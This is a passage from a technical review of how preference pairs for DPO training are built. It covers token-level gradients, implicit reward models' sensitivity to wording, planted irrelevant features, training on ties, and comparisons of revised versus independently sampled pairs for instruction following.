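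The terms differ in size. Raising a token's score by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount, where $p$ is its current probability. After "The devil is in the", the word "details" is almost certain, so its term is tiny. Most of the useful signal comes from the one or two tokens where the model starts the required sentence rather than another. An unexpected plot detail can easily produce a larger gradient than the rest of the required sentence.

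DPO can still learn which tokens matter, because the push towards the right ending recurs across pairs while the plot details vary. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) notes that DPO can learn different rewards for different tokens but needs a large training set to do so accurately.

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked each token's share of the implicit reward during training. The tokens with the largest rewards early on overlapped only partly with those at the end. Earlier work had found large rewards on punctuation and line breaks, a pattern Zhao and colleagues attribute to the early stage of training. Their method gives more weight to tokens with large implicit rewards and less to tokens where the reference model was uncertain. On one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, from 40.8%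 to 50.6%, but the score on another, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Neither result shows that the extra weight went to tokens that decide compliance, because a token can also have a large implicit reward when the model has learned an irrelevant habit.

### What cancels in a revised pair

If the chosen story is the rejected one with a corrected final sentence, each token before that sentence follows the same text in both, so its two gradient terms are equal and opposite. *TAB-PO* (2026) shows that these terms cancel exactly up to the first token that differs. In the example, 393 tokens contribute nothing to the update, which comes entirely from the ending.

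The position of the correction matters, though. If the prompt fixes the first sentence instead, the rest of the story has the same words in both responses but follows different openings, so the gradients need not cancel. The loss pushes the probability of the remaining text up after the right opening and down after the wrong one, even though the text itself is fine.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses how DPO's effect depends on where two responses differ. When they differ only in their last token, DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, as intended. When they differ in one token in the middle, a training step is likely to lower both probabilities, and the chosen response's probability falls more when the shared ending is longer. The margin can still improve because the rejected response's probability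 falls even further.

*GAW-PO* (2026) lists two earlier remedies. One adds a term to the loss that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. The other drops pairs whose responses have similar internal representations, which would probably discard many revised pairs, including good ones. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a more targeted option, which creates a new chosen response by improving the rejected one, using the original chosen response as a reference, and gives extra weight to the tokens that differ.

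### Distinguishable preferences and learning speed

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) gives an early theoretical result on how fast DPO learns. Im and Li trained models to say whether they would make a given statement. Each set of statements concerned one persona, such as "agreeableness", with 500 statements that fit the persona and 500 that did not. The chosen answer was "Yes" for statements that fit and "No" for those that did not.

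Im and Li call a preference more distinguishable if the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement are further apart. Let $D$ be the distance between the two average representations and $d$ the number of dimensions. Their first theorem limits how far the weights $W$ of the model's last layer can move in $t$ steps:

$$\lVert W(t)-W(0)\rVert \;\le\; 6\,\beta'\,\eta\,t\,\frac{D}{\sqrt d}$$

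where $\beta' = \beta\sqrt d$. The theorem assumes that training changes only the last layer, that the representations have limited spread and no very heavy tails, that $D$ is at most $\sqrt d$, and that the learning rate is small. It holds with high probability.

This is an upper bound on speed, so it does not by itself prove that distinguishable preferences are learned faster. A second theorem gives a lower bound that holds for a limited number of steps. If the spread is small enough, the boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns towards a near-optimal direction at a rate of at least some constant times $D$.

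Im and Li also analyse how a model learns several preferences at once. The first training step follows the average of their difference vectors. If two preferences have perpendicular difference vectors of lengths 3 and 1, this step improves the preference with the longer vector nine times as much as the other, the same ratio as in the length example.

In the experiments on Llama-2-7B, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable of five personas, whether training updated only the last layer or the whole model. When two personas were trained together, the difference in how fast their losses fell was larger when the gap in predicted priority was larger. Mistral-7B behaved similarly. These results support the claim that distinguishability affects learning speed even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. But the distances are between prompts, since the answers are always "Yes" or "No",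 and no experiment tested which feature a model learns first when a relevant and an irrelevant feature could both explain the same label.

Later work mostly studies the size of the gap between two responses. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that sampling more pairs with large margins speeds up convergence. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Two responses can differ greatly without differing much in quality, so *DCRM* (2025) compares the reward gap with the total distance between the responses. It hypothesises that training works best when useful differences make up a large share of all differences.

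### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

A separate reward model and DPO can learn different things even when they start from the same language model and use the same pairs and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They call a reward model explicit if an added output layer, or head, computes the reward from the network's internal representation of the whole response. DPO's implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

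Suppose training takes one step on a pair, and we then look at the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. If only the head changes, the explicit reward changes by

$$\eta\,\sigma(-M)\;h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big[h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big]$$

where $h$ is the internal representation, a list of numbers, and the dot is the dot product. The reward rises if the new response is represented more like the chosen response than the rejected one. The words matter only through the representation, so a paraphrase with a similar representation gets a similar change.

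Implicit rewards work differently because raising one token's probability lowers the probability of others. Suppose a model answering a question gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "certainly" 30%, "no" 10% and "nope" 10%. We train it on a pair in which "yes" beats "no". A small step raises the score of "yes" by one unit and lowers that of "no" by one. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the log-probabilities change by about +0.6 units for "yes", −1.4 for "no" and −0.4 for both "certainly" and "nope". The implicit reward of "certainly" falls even though it means the same as "yes", and because it falls as much as that of "nope", the step doesn't train the model to prefer either one over the other.

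Razin and colleagues' theorem generalises this example. It assumes that internal representations stay fixed, that training responses are one token long, that both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. Under these assumptions, the implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never occurred as training responses is exactly 50% throughout training. The explicit reward model eventually gets every pair right that the max-margin direction in its representations gets right, so it generalises well only if those representations are good.

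For longer responses, the change in implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response. When the training response is the chosen one, matching tokens in similar contexts raise the new response's reward, while different tokens that could easily replace each other tend to lower it. A paraphrase of a good response can therefore lose reward.

#### Paraphrases and translations

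Razin and colleagues first tested this with short answers to persona questions, using four small models. The chosen answers expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected answers expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked all the original answers correctly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit models fell to about 2%.

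An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit reward models had learned something that made them score the wrong answer higher. The wording probably contributed, because the paraphrased agreements began with "My response would be" and half of the original rejected answers also began with "My". This fits the idea that implicit rewards depend on surface tokens, but other paraphrases might give a much less extreme result.

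In the larger experiments, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either 2,000 general chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. They checked that both kinds of model fitted the training data about equally well. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
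| UltraFeedback | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The gap between implicit and explicit models closes on new RewardMATH pairs, where both are nearly perfect. It reverses when models trained on chat judge mathematics and code. The implicit models scored 73.7% on one mathematics test and 83.0% on code, compared with 51.3% and 75.4% for the explicit models. The chat-trained models tied on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the reversal to future work.

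The chat results are weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording than they first appear. Explicit models were more accurate on reworded responses, but they were also more accurate before the rewording. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by between 6 and 7 points, and translation lowered it more for the explicit models. Razin and colleagues reply that new chat pairs already resemble a change of wording, since they share meaning but not surface form with the training pairs. The mathematics result is much clearer. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 51.5% for the implicit models and did not fall for the explicit ones, although the two mathematics datasets may differ in more than wording.

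#### Other explanations

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can recognise correct answers without being able to produce them. This counts against a popular alternative explanation, that DPO models have to learn to write good responses, which is harder than recognising them. They also trained an implicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but generated no valid routes.

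Experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model tested two further explanations for the gap. The gap remained when the explicit model used the representations of all the tokens instead of just the last one, and when the reference model was dropped from the implicit reward.

These experiments measure how well the models rank responses, and a DPO model's own writing could be better or worse than its rankings suggest. Some instructions also require sensitivity to exact words. If a story must end with "The devil is in the details", a paraphrase fails the constraint, and a reward model that gives both endings the same score is wrong.

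## Training experiments with a planted irrelevant difference

In ordinary preference data, two responses differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference a model has learned. Some researchers therefore plant a difference they know is irrelevant, then check whether the trained model ignores it, as it should.

### Capital letters and changed stories

Cheng and colleagues built two small tasks to test whether irrelevant differences harm learning. In the letter task, each prompt asks for a certain number of copies of a letter, such as 12 copies of "a", and either case is acceptable. The rejected answer is wrong and in lower case. The chosen answer is correct, and its case depends on the training set. It is in lower case in revised pairs, so that only correctness differs, and in capitals in what Cheng and colleagues call interfering pairs.

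Training on interfering pairs quickly raised the share of capitals in the model's answers, but it improved task accuracy less than training on revised pairs. Cheng and colleagues plot both results as curves, without tabulating exact values. The harm is that the model learns less about the task, not that it writes in capitals, since either case is acceptable.

This fits the theory of the last two sections. Capitals appear in every chosen answer and in no rejected one, so case predicts the label perfectly, and it is much easier to detect than a count. Learning the case also weakens the training signal for the count. Suppose the model begins an answer in capitals 1% of the time and never changes case within an answer. If training raises that to 99%, the reward margin reaches about 0.92 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, even if the model counts no better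 than before. The multiplier on the pair's gradient then falls from 0.5 to 0.29, so the pair's training signal for the count is a little over half as strong.

The interfering pairs also never compare a right count with a wrong one in the same letter case. If the wrong answer has 11 letters, training makes the model more likely to stop after 12 uppercase letters and less likely to stop after 11 lowercase ones. The model may not transfer what it learns about one letter case to the other.

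The experiment can't show whether the model learned the count poorly because the two answers differed in letter case or because case predicted which answer was chosen, since both were true of every pair. It would help to train on another set where the two answers always differ in case but the chosen one is in capitals only half the time. If the model still learned the count poorly, the difference itself would be the cause.

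In the story task, the prompt asks for a story that starts with one given sentence and ends with another. The rejected story lacks one of them. In a revised pair, the chosen response is the same story with both sentences in place. In an interfering pair, the chosen response is a different story with both sentences attached. After training on interfering pairs, the model was less accurate than before.

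The cause of that drop depends on where the different stories came from, which Cheng and colleagues don't explain. If the same model wrote all the stories in the same way, the plot would be unrelated to the label and the changes would be noise, which slows learning but would not normally make a model worse than it was before training. If a stronger model wrote the replacements, or the same few stories recurred, style or plot could predict the label as well as capitals do. Attaching sentences to a finished story may also leave abrupt joins, which could mark the chosen response.

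Training may also have made correct behaviour less likely. A rejected story that lacks the required opening may still have the required ending, and DPO lowers the probability of that ending along with the rest of the rejected text. In a revised pair, the chosen response has the same ending, which largely offsets this decrease, but the same ending may not offset it when it follows a different story. This could explain a fall below the starting accuracy even if no irrelevant feature predicted the label, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it.

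The two results may have different causes. In the letter task, Cheng and colleagues measured the planted feature directly and found that the model learned it. In the story task, they measured only accuracy, so the drop is evidence that changing the stories hurts accuracy, but not that the model learned to prefer a kind of story.

### Planted features that had little effect

A planted feature does not always hurt performance. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues planted nine patterns in training data for mathematics, questions about documents, and writing under constraints. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the data. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using DPO, supervised fine-tuning (which imitates the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones) and a third method.

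The table gives average accuracy across the three models for four of the patterns, first with 10% of the data affected and then with 90%.

| Planted pattern | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 77.5% → 78.1% | 55.1% → 56.7% |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 31.1% → 30.2% | 39.9% → 42.3% |
| Documents: the chosen answer is "no answer" | 30.9% → 28.4% | 46.5% → 10.8% |
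| Writing: correct responses use a three-word vocabulary | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.5% → 32.9% |

DPO looks robust here, but it may not be, because Shuieh and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether the models had adopted the planted feature. A model that learned to favour solutions containing "the" would be no less accurate, because nearly every solution contains the word anyway. Measuring correctness in the letter task would also have missed the spread of capitals.

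DPO may also have barely changed the models. On the document questions, seven of the eight DPO averages lie between 30.1% and 31.1%, regardless of the pattern or how common it was. The DPO runs used less than a sixth of the supervised runs' learning rate and went through the data once instead of three times. Scores from before training would show how far DPO moved the models, but Shuieh and colleagues do not report any.

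The other two writing tasks provide little evidence about instruction following, because DPO averaged below 14% on both at either level, which left almost no room for a decline. In one example from these tasks, the chosen response ends every sentence with "upon", but the prompt explicitly asks for that, so the ending is a constraint and not an irrelevant feature.

### Training on ties

Revised pairs do not directly remove a preference that the model already has, but ties can. In the letter task, the two answers in a revised pair differ in count but have the same case. A tie would instead pair an answer of 12 small letters with one of 12 capitals, and a coin flip would decide which to label as chosen.

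Random labels may seem useless, but they lower the weight on any feature that the model wrongly uses to separate the two responses. Take two equally compliant stories whose lengths differ by $d$, and the weighted-sum reward from before. The compliance difference is zero, so the margin of the longer story over the shorter one is $m = w_s d$, and no step on this pair can change the compliance weight. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the length weight by

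$$+\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,d \;\text{ if the longer story is chosen,} \qquad -\eta\,\sigma(m)\,d \;\text{ if the shorter one is.}$$

Each happens half the time, so the average change is

$$-\frac{\eta}{2}\big[\sigma(m)-\sigma(-m)\big]d = -\frac{\eta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

The function $\tanh$ is zero at zero, has the same sign as its input and levels off at 1 and −1. If the model scores the longer story higher by a margin of 2, it gives the label "shorter" a lower probability than "longer", so "shorter" causes a larger update. The label "shorter" lowers the length weight by 0.88 and "longer" raises it by 0.12 (in units of $\eta d$), so the weight falls by 0.38 on average. If the model scores shorter stories higher, the signs reverse and the weight rises towards zero.

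When the model favours neither response, $m = 0$ and both steps have size 0.5, so they cancel on average. A single coin flip still moves the weight, but in a random direction. All margins are zero at the start of DPO, so ties have no average effect until the model begins to favour one of the responses.

In the earlier table's case where the compliant story was always the longer one, the fit gave compliance and length a weight of 1.10 each, because the ordinary pairs determine only the sum of the two weights. If we add any number of ties between stories of different lengths, the best fit gives compliance a weight of 2.20 and length zero. For the labeller who also prefers longer stories, adding one tie per ordinary pair (with a length difference of 1) cuts the length weight from 1.00 to about 0.13. The model then picks the longer of two equally compliant stories 53% of the time instead of 73%.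 Some bias remains because the labeller's original choices are still in the data.

In the original tie-training experiments, Moya and colleagues first used the neural network whose accuracy had stuck near 25% on pairs with the shortcut reversed. Adding ties raised this to about 70%. In their hotel experiment, adding ties raised accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7% on test pairs that reversed the correlation between irrelevant details and quality. Accuracy on pairs like the training pairs stayed at about 92%.

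The responses in these ties were only approximately equal in quality, as will often happen in practice, because rewriting a response to change its style tends to change its quality a little. But if the difference is large enough that one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't, random labels reduce the weight on compliance too.

Whether two responses tie also depends on the prompt. Twelve lowercase letters and twelve capitals tie only if the prompt allows either case. Even if all the ties come from such prompts, the training data needs pairs in which the prompt requires capitals, or the model may learn to ignore case.

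### Choosing which ties to use

Ties add training time, and those whose two responses the model already rates equally have no effect on average. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs alone and use it to score a pool of possible ties. They then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the best ties.

For the weighted-sum model, they derive how much each tie would reduce the average squared contribution of irrelevant features to the reward margin. The reduction depends on the size and direction of the tie's push, and some ties increase the contribution instead. For instance, if the responses in a tie differ in both length and bold type, correcting a preference for length can increase an unwanted preference for bold type.

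Computing the influence requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. A rule that needs less computation uses only the two responses' implicit rewards and picks the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative. Moya and colleagues prove that this is the best rule on average among those that use only margins. The proof holds to first order for small tie weights and assumes that differences between tied responses are normally distributed, with the same pattern of correlations as the irrelevant features in the ordinary data.

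They tested both rules on simulated data and two language model tasks:

- **Hotels.** The better hotel depends on price, distance and star rating, plus a fixed random term. Seven other details, such as the building's age, usually track quality in training. Each tie pairs the better hotel's profile with a copy in which these seven details come from another hotel.
- **Emojis.** One response to a prompt is safe and the other is not, and the safe one is always preferred. Moya and colleagues inserted blue diamond emojis, usually more of them in the safe response. Each tie pairs a safe response with the same text without the emojis.

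A model could pass a test that reverses the correlation by learning the opposite shortcut, such as preferring fewer emojis. Moya and colleagues therefore also tested pairs in which the irrelevant features don't predict which response is better. The table gives accuracy on these pairs.

| Setting | Ties selected | No ties | Random selection | Largest margins | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
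| Weighted-sum model | 100 of 500 | 71.0% | 77.1% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 500 of 2,000 | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 500 of 2,000 | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Choosing ties by margin gave most of the benefit of using the whole pool. In the weighted-sum model, 100 chosen ties worked about as well as 300 random ones. The gain was smaller for a small neural network on simulated data, which scored 73.8% with 500 chosen ties and 71.1% with 500 random ones. The influence rule takes more computation but did not clearly beat the margin rule in any setting, and it did worse on emojis. In the weighted-sum model, the formula behind the influence rule correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm for 99.8% of individual ties.

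With the correlations reversed, the differences were larger. Accuracy on hotels was 30.5% without ties, 74.6% with 500 random ties and 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by margin. On emojis, accuracy was 59.3% with the random ties and 68.4% with those chosen by margin. With all 2,000 ties in the pool, accuracy on emojis was only 75.5%, so the model still relied on emojis to some extent.

Ties can also lower accuracy on pairs that resemble the training data, where the irrelevant feature helps predict the label. On emojis this accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, and in the weighted-sum model from 86.0% to 84.2%. On hotels it barely changed. Perhaps a small model can easily extract a hotel's price and rating, but safety is harder to classify, so a clue like the number of emojis helps more there.

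Training on ties after a model had finished preference training gave less convincing results. On hotels, continuing from the trained model with all 2,000 ties raised accuracy on the uninformative pairs from 73.4% to 86.9%. But the average squared margin between tied responses, which should be close to zero, rose from 27.4 to 32.8. Training from the original starting point instead brought it down to 0.48. A model can therefore rank more pairs correctly while still giving very different rewards to equally good responses.

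Moya and colleagues repeated the language model experiments on a different model, Qwen3-4B, and selection by margin again beat random selection. With 500 ties, selection by margin gave 62.6% accuracy on reversed pairs for hotels, against 27.2% for random selection. For emojis, it gave 71.1% against 63.4%. The researchers ran this comparison only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

The evidence about instruction following is indirect, because the preferred response was the better hotel or the safe answer rather than the one that met a constraint. Accuracy measured which of two given responses received the higher implicit reward, not what the trained models would write. Moya and colleagues also knew the irrelevant feature in advance and used it to construct both the ties and the tests. A developer has no reason to expect ties that differ in length to remove a preference for emojis.

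It can also be hard to tell whether two responses are equally good. The discussion under Thornley and colleagues' post considers a developer who can't observe quality directly but has a careful judgement that correlates with it. Ties based on that judgement can reduce reliance on cruder signs of quality, but they can't correct errors in the judgement itself. For example, a verifier that checks only the last sentence would give the same score to a complete story and a response containing only that sentence. Training on this tie would teach the model to ignore whether the story is there.

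### Ties from other prompts

Researchers can make approximate ties without knowing which feature is irrelevant. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, do this for reward models by borrowing responses from other prompts. Suppose the prompt asks for a story, and the borrowed responses are a recipe and a cover letter. Neither answers the prompt, so the pair counts as a tie, even if the recipe is longer and full of bold type. If only one response is borrowed, the one written for the prompt wins.

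For each original pair, Liu and colleagues borrow the responses from two other pairs. This gives eight comparisons between a response to the prompt and a borrowed one, and six ties between borrowed responses. They give ties their own label, with a target probability of 50%, instead of picking a winner at random. This has the same average effect as random labels but without the noise.

The method raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Liu and colleagues also trained two chat models with DPO, one using the original reward model and one using the improved version. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 33.5% and 52.5%, respectively. These are large gains in general quality, but neither benchmark measures compliance with constraints separately.

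Borrowed responses teach compliance only crudely. If a prompt asks for a story with a particular ending, a story without that ending still beats a borrowed recipe, so the reward model can get the comparison right by checking the topic and ignoring the ending. Ties between borrowed responses can even teach the model to ignore a constraint that the prompt sets. If the prompt requires capitals, for example, a borrowed recipe in capitals ties with a borrowed letter in lower case.

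Liu and colleagues argue that training on the enlarged dataset removes any effect of prompt-independent features on the preference. But the original pairs keep their labels, so if the labeller likes bold type, the enlarged dataset dilutes that preference without removing it. Moya and colleagues point out that their own theory does not cover these ties either. Responses to different prompts usually differ in relevant features too, so training on them can change the weights on those features.

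*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) presents Crome, a method that creates pairs of responses differing in a relevant attribute, such as factual accuracy, so that the reward model learns to respond to it. Crome then places these pairs and the original ones under unrelated questions and labels them as ties. A version for instructions could use revised pairs to teach each constraint and ties between compliant responses to teach the model to ignore other differences. For the letter task, it would compare 12 small letters with 11 to teach the count, and with 12 capitals to teach that case does not matter.

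## Comparisons of ways to build preference pairs

Experiments with planted differences, such as capital letters, show the harm clearly, but ordinary preference data are messier, so these experiments don't show how much a developer would gain by removing irrelevant differences from a real dataset. Several groups have studied this by building preference pairs in different ways and training the same model on each version. Their estimates of the effect differ, partly because most of the comparisons also change who wrote the chosen responses or how many constraints separate them from the rejected ones.

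### Revising failed responses

The method that Cheng and colleagues propose, SPaR, uses two copies of one language model. The actor answers prompts, and the refiner judges and revises the answers. Both copies first learn from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. The actor imitates its responses to 8,000 prompts with several constraints each, and the refiner imitates its judgements and minimal corrections on 5,000 others. Each round of the main loop then uses 10,000 new prompts:

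1. The actor samples several responses to each prompt.
2. The refiner judges each response several times, and a majority vote decides whether it follows the instruction. Responses that fail become the rejected ones.
3. The refiner writes several revisions of a failed response and judges each of them. If none passes, it revises the revisions, and continues until one does. This is a tree search, with the failed response at the root.
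4. The actor trains with DPO on the pairs, with the passing revision as the chosen response. The refiner trains on its own successful revisions and on the majority judgements.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The IFEval figure averages the strict and loose scores, each calculated by prompt and by constraint. FollowBench has 820 instructions with several types of constraint, such as content, style and format. Its scoring is split between programs and a judge model.

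| Model | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9 | 63.5 |
| After imitating the stronger model | 78.0 | 66.8 |
| SPaR, round 1 | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| SPaR, round 2 | 81.1 | 68.2 |
| SPaR, round 3 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | 79.3 | 67.0 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 79.9 | 67.3 |
| SELF | 80.4 | 64.8 |

Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding use pairs of independently generated responses that the model judges itself. SELF trains on revised responses without pairing them with rejected ones. It scored slightly higher on IFEval than SPaR's first round, so a model can get a good part of the IFEval gain from revisions without preference pairs. On FollowBench, most of SPaR's improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, before preference training began.

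Removing the revised pairs is a more direct test. Without them, the IFEval score fell by 2.6 points counted by prompt, or about 14 of the 541 prompts, and by 1.6 points counted by constraint. The FollowBench score fell by 3.1 points to 65.7, about a point lower than before preference training.

These drops probably overstate the effect of irrelevant differences. With independent samples, a prompt can supply a pair only if the actor sometimes responds correctly, whereas the refiner can produce a chosen response even when the actor always fails. Revision therefore adds harder prompts as well as closer pairs. Removing only the tree search lowered the same three measures by 2.0, 0.8 and 1.7 points, which Cheng and colleagues suggest was because the training data had fewer pairs and lacked difficult examples.

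The revised pairs were also only a little more alike than independent ones, with an average string similarity of 0.90 against 0.85. If we read these figures as the share of text that matches, revision cut the differing share from 15% to 10%, and some of that 10% is the correction itself. Two responses from the same model to a prompt with many constraints are usually much more alike than the stories of Little Red Riding Hood and Hansel and Gretel.

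Revision can introduce errors too. On 200 test cases, the final refiner judged 90.5% of its own revisions to be correct, but GPT-4o accepted only 79.0%. If GPT-4o's judgments are correct, about one in five revisions still breaks the instruction, and the refiner misses many of them.

### A revision or a fresh answer from a stronger model

In revised pairs, the chosen response often comes from a better writer, so it is hard to tell whether a gain is due to the writer's quality or the similarity of the two responses. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* by adding a control in which the stronger model writes a new answer instead of revising an existing one. They built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4-turbo as reviser and judge, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each.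 They call their revision method CLAIR.

| Dataset | Rejected response | Chosen response | Token overlap | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama's answer | GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43% | 1,108 |
| Stronger Preferred | Llama's answer | GPT-4-turbo's fresh answer | 24% | 1,607 |
| On-policy judge | Worse of two Llama answers | Better of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Worse of two answers by other models | Better of the two | 18% | 1,203 |

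Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both responses divided by the number that occur in either. As with SPaR, revision produced only slightly closer pairs than sampling the same model twice.

GPT-4-turbo was told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, so its revisions did more than fix mistakes. In one example, Llama writes that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris. The revision makes the relevant correction, to three. It also adds a remark about the city's fame as a culinary capital, and including that is a matter of taste.

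D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained with several loss functions, including one of their own, APO-zero, defined as $-\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-)$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Unlike DPO, which can make both responses less probable, APO-zero directly rewards a rise in the chosen response's probability. The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of hard questions with known answers. "Imitation" in the table means supervised fine-tuning.

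| Dataset | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August | Imitation, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 | +2.70 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 | +5.05 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 | +4.20 |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 | +2.85 |

Training Llama to imitate GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers helped, but training it to prefer them over its own answers did harm. The GPT-4-turbo answers were therefore good, and the damage came from how they differed from the rejected ones. Because one model wrote all the preferred answers and the other wrote all the rejected ones, habits that distinguish GPT-4-turbo from Llama predict the label. This result is the best evidence so far that irrelevant differences can do serious harm in realistic training.

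The case for revision over ordinary sampling is weaker. With plain DPO, CLAIR did worse than the on-policy judge in June and about the same in August. On AlpacaEval 2, CLAIR gained 2.65 points, while the on-policy judge gained 4.98. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the difference in results between losses to DPO's loose control over the chosen response's probability. But GPT-4-turbo also revised every chosen response in CLAIR, so some features of its writing still predict the label. DPO on CLAIR lengthened the model's responses by 966 characters, compared with 341 for the on-policy judge, which suggests that training on the revisions made the model elaborate more.

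The table's figures are also optimistic because each comes from whichever of 18 checkpoints scored highest on the test itself. CLAIR with APO-zero gained an average of 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August across all 18 checkpoints, still more than any other combination. MixEval-Hard mostly tests knowledge and reasoning, so these results provide little evidence about how well models follow constraints.

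### Shared openings and gaps in compliance

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, controlled compliance much more tightly. They generated 48,000 prompts, each with four to six constraints from a list of 23 that a program can check, such as an exact number of parentheses or a word limit for every sentence. A verifier counted how many constraints each response met, so they could build datasets in which every chosen response met exactly one, two or three more constraints than its rejected partner. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they trained, wrote both responses in each pair, so the chosen response never came from a stronger model.

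The study built preference pairs in two ways. For independent pairs, the model wrote 64 separate responses to each prompt. For pairs with a shared opening, a tree search wrote each response in chunks, tried four continuations at a time, and paired two responses that branched from the same partial text.

The table groups their results by the size of the compliance gap. Each figure is an average over four datasets, two with four-constraint prompts and two with five-constraint prompts. The harder test uses new prompts with four IFEval constraints each, and a response passes only if it meets all four.

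| Compliance gap | IFEval, independent | IFEval, shared opening | Harder test, independent | Harder test, shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 constraint | 73.5 | 74.7 | 32.3 | 33.6 |
| 2 constraints | 76.2 | 76.7 | 35.9 | 37.0 |
| 3 constraints | 77.8 | 77.8 | 37.2 | 38.0 |

Widening the gap from one constraint to three added 3.0 to 4.9 points, while sharing an opening added at most 1.3. In another set of 16 comparisons, which included mixtures of different gaps, shared openings raised scores by an average of 0.5 points on IFEval and 1.7 on the harder test. Scores were higher with shared openings in 11 of the 16 comparisons on IFEval and 14 on the harder test. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit is consistent but too small to justify tree search in ordinary settings.

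The benefit of a shared opening also depended on how many constraints separated the responses. It raised IFEval scores by 1.3 points when there was one constraint between them, but did not improve scores when there were three.

This experiment probably understates the value of a minimal revision. The model writes the two responses separately after the branch, so they can still differ in plot, wording and length. A minimal revision can keep the text the same after the correction as well as before it.

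### Contrast in compliance and contrast in everything else

SPaR and CLAIR are based on the idea that the two responses in a pair should be similar, yet Kim and colleagues got their best results from responses that were far apart. These findings are compatible because two responses can differ greatly in compliance and still be similar in other ways. For example, a story that misses three constraints may share nearly every sentence with a revision that fixes all three. Two unrelated stories differ in much more than compliance, even if the only compliance difference is that one misses a single constraint.

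A rough calculation shows why both distances matter. Suppose each pair differs by $\Delta$ in compliance, and the irrelevant differences push the reward in a random direction with typical size $s$. Over $n$ pairs, the pushes towards compliance add up to $n\Delta$, while the random ones partly cancel and reach a typical size of only $\sqrt{n}\,s$. The ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{n\Delta}{\sqrt{n}\,s} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\Delta}{s}$$

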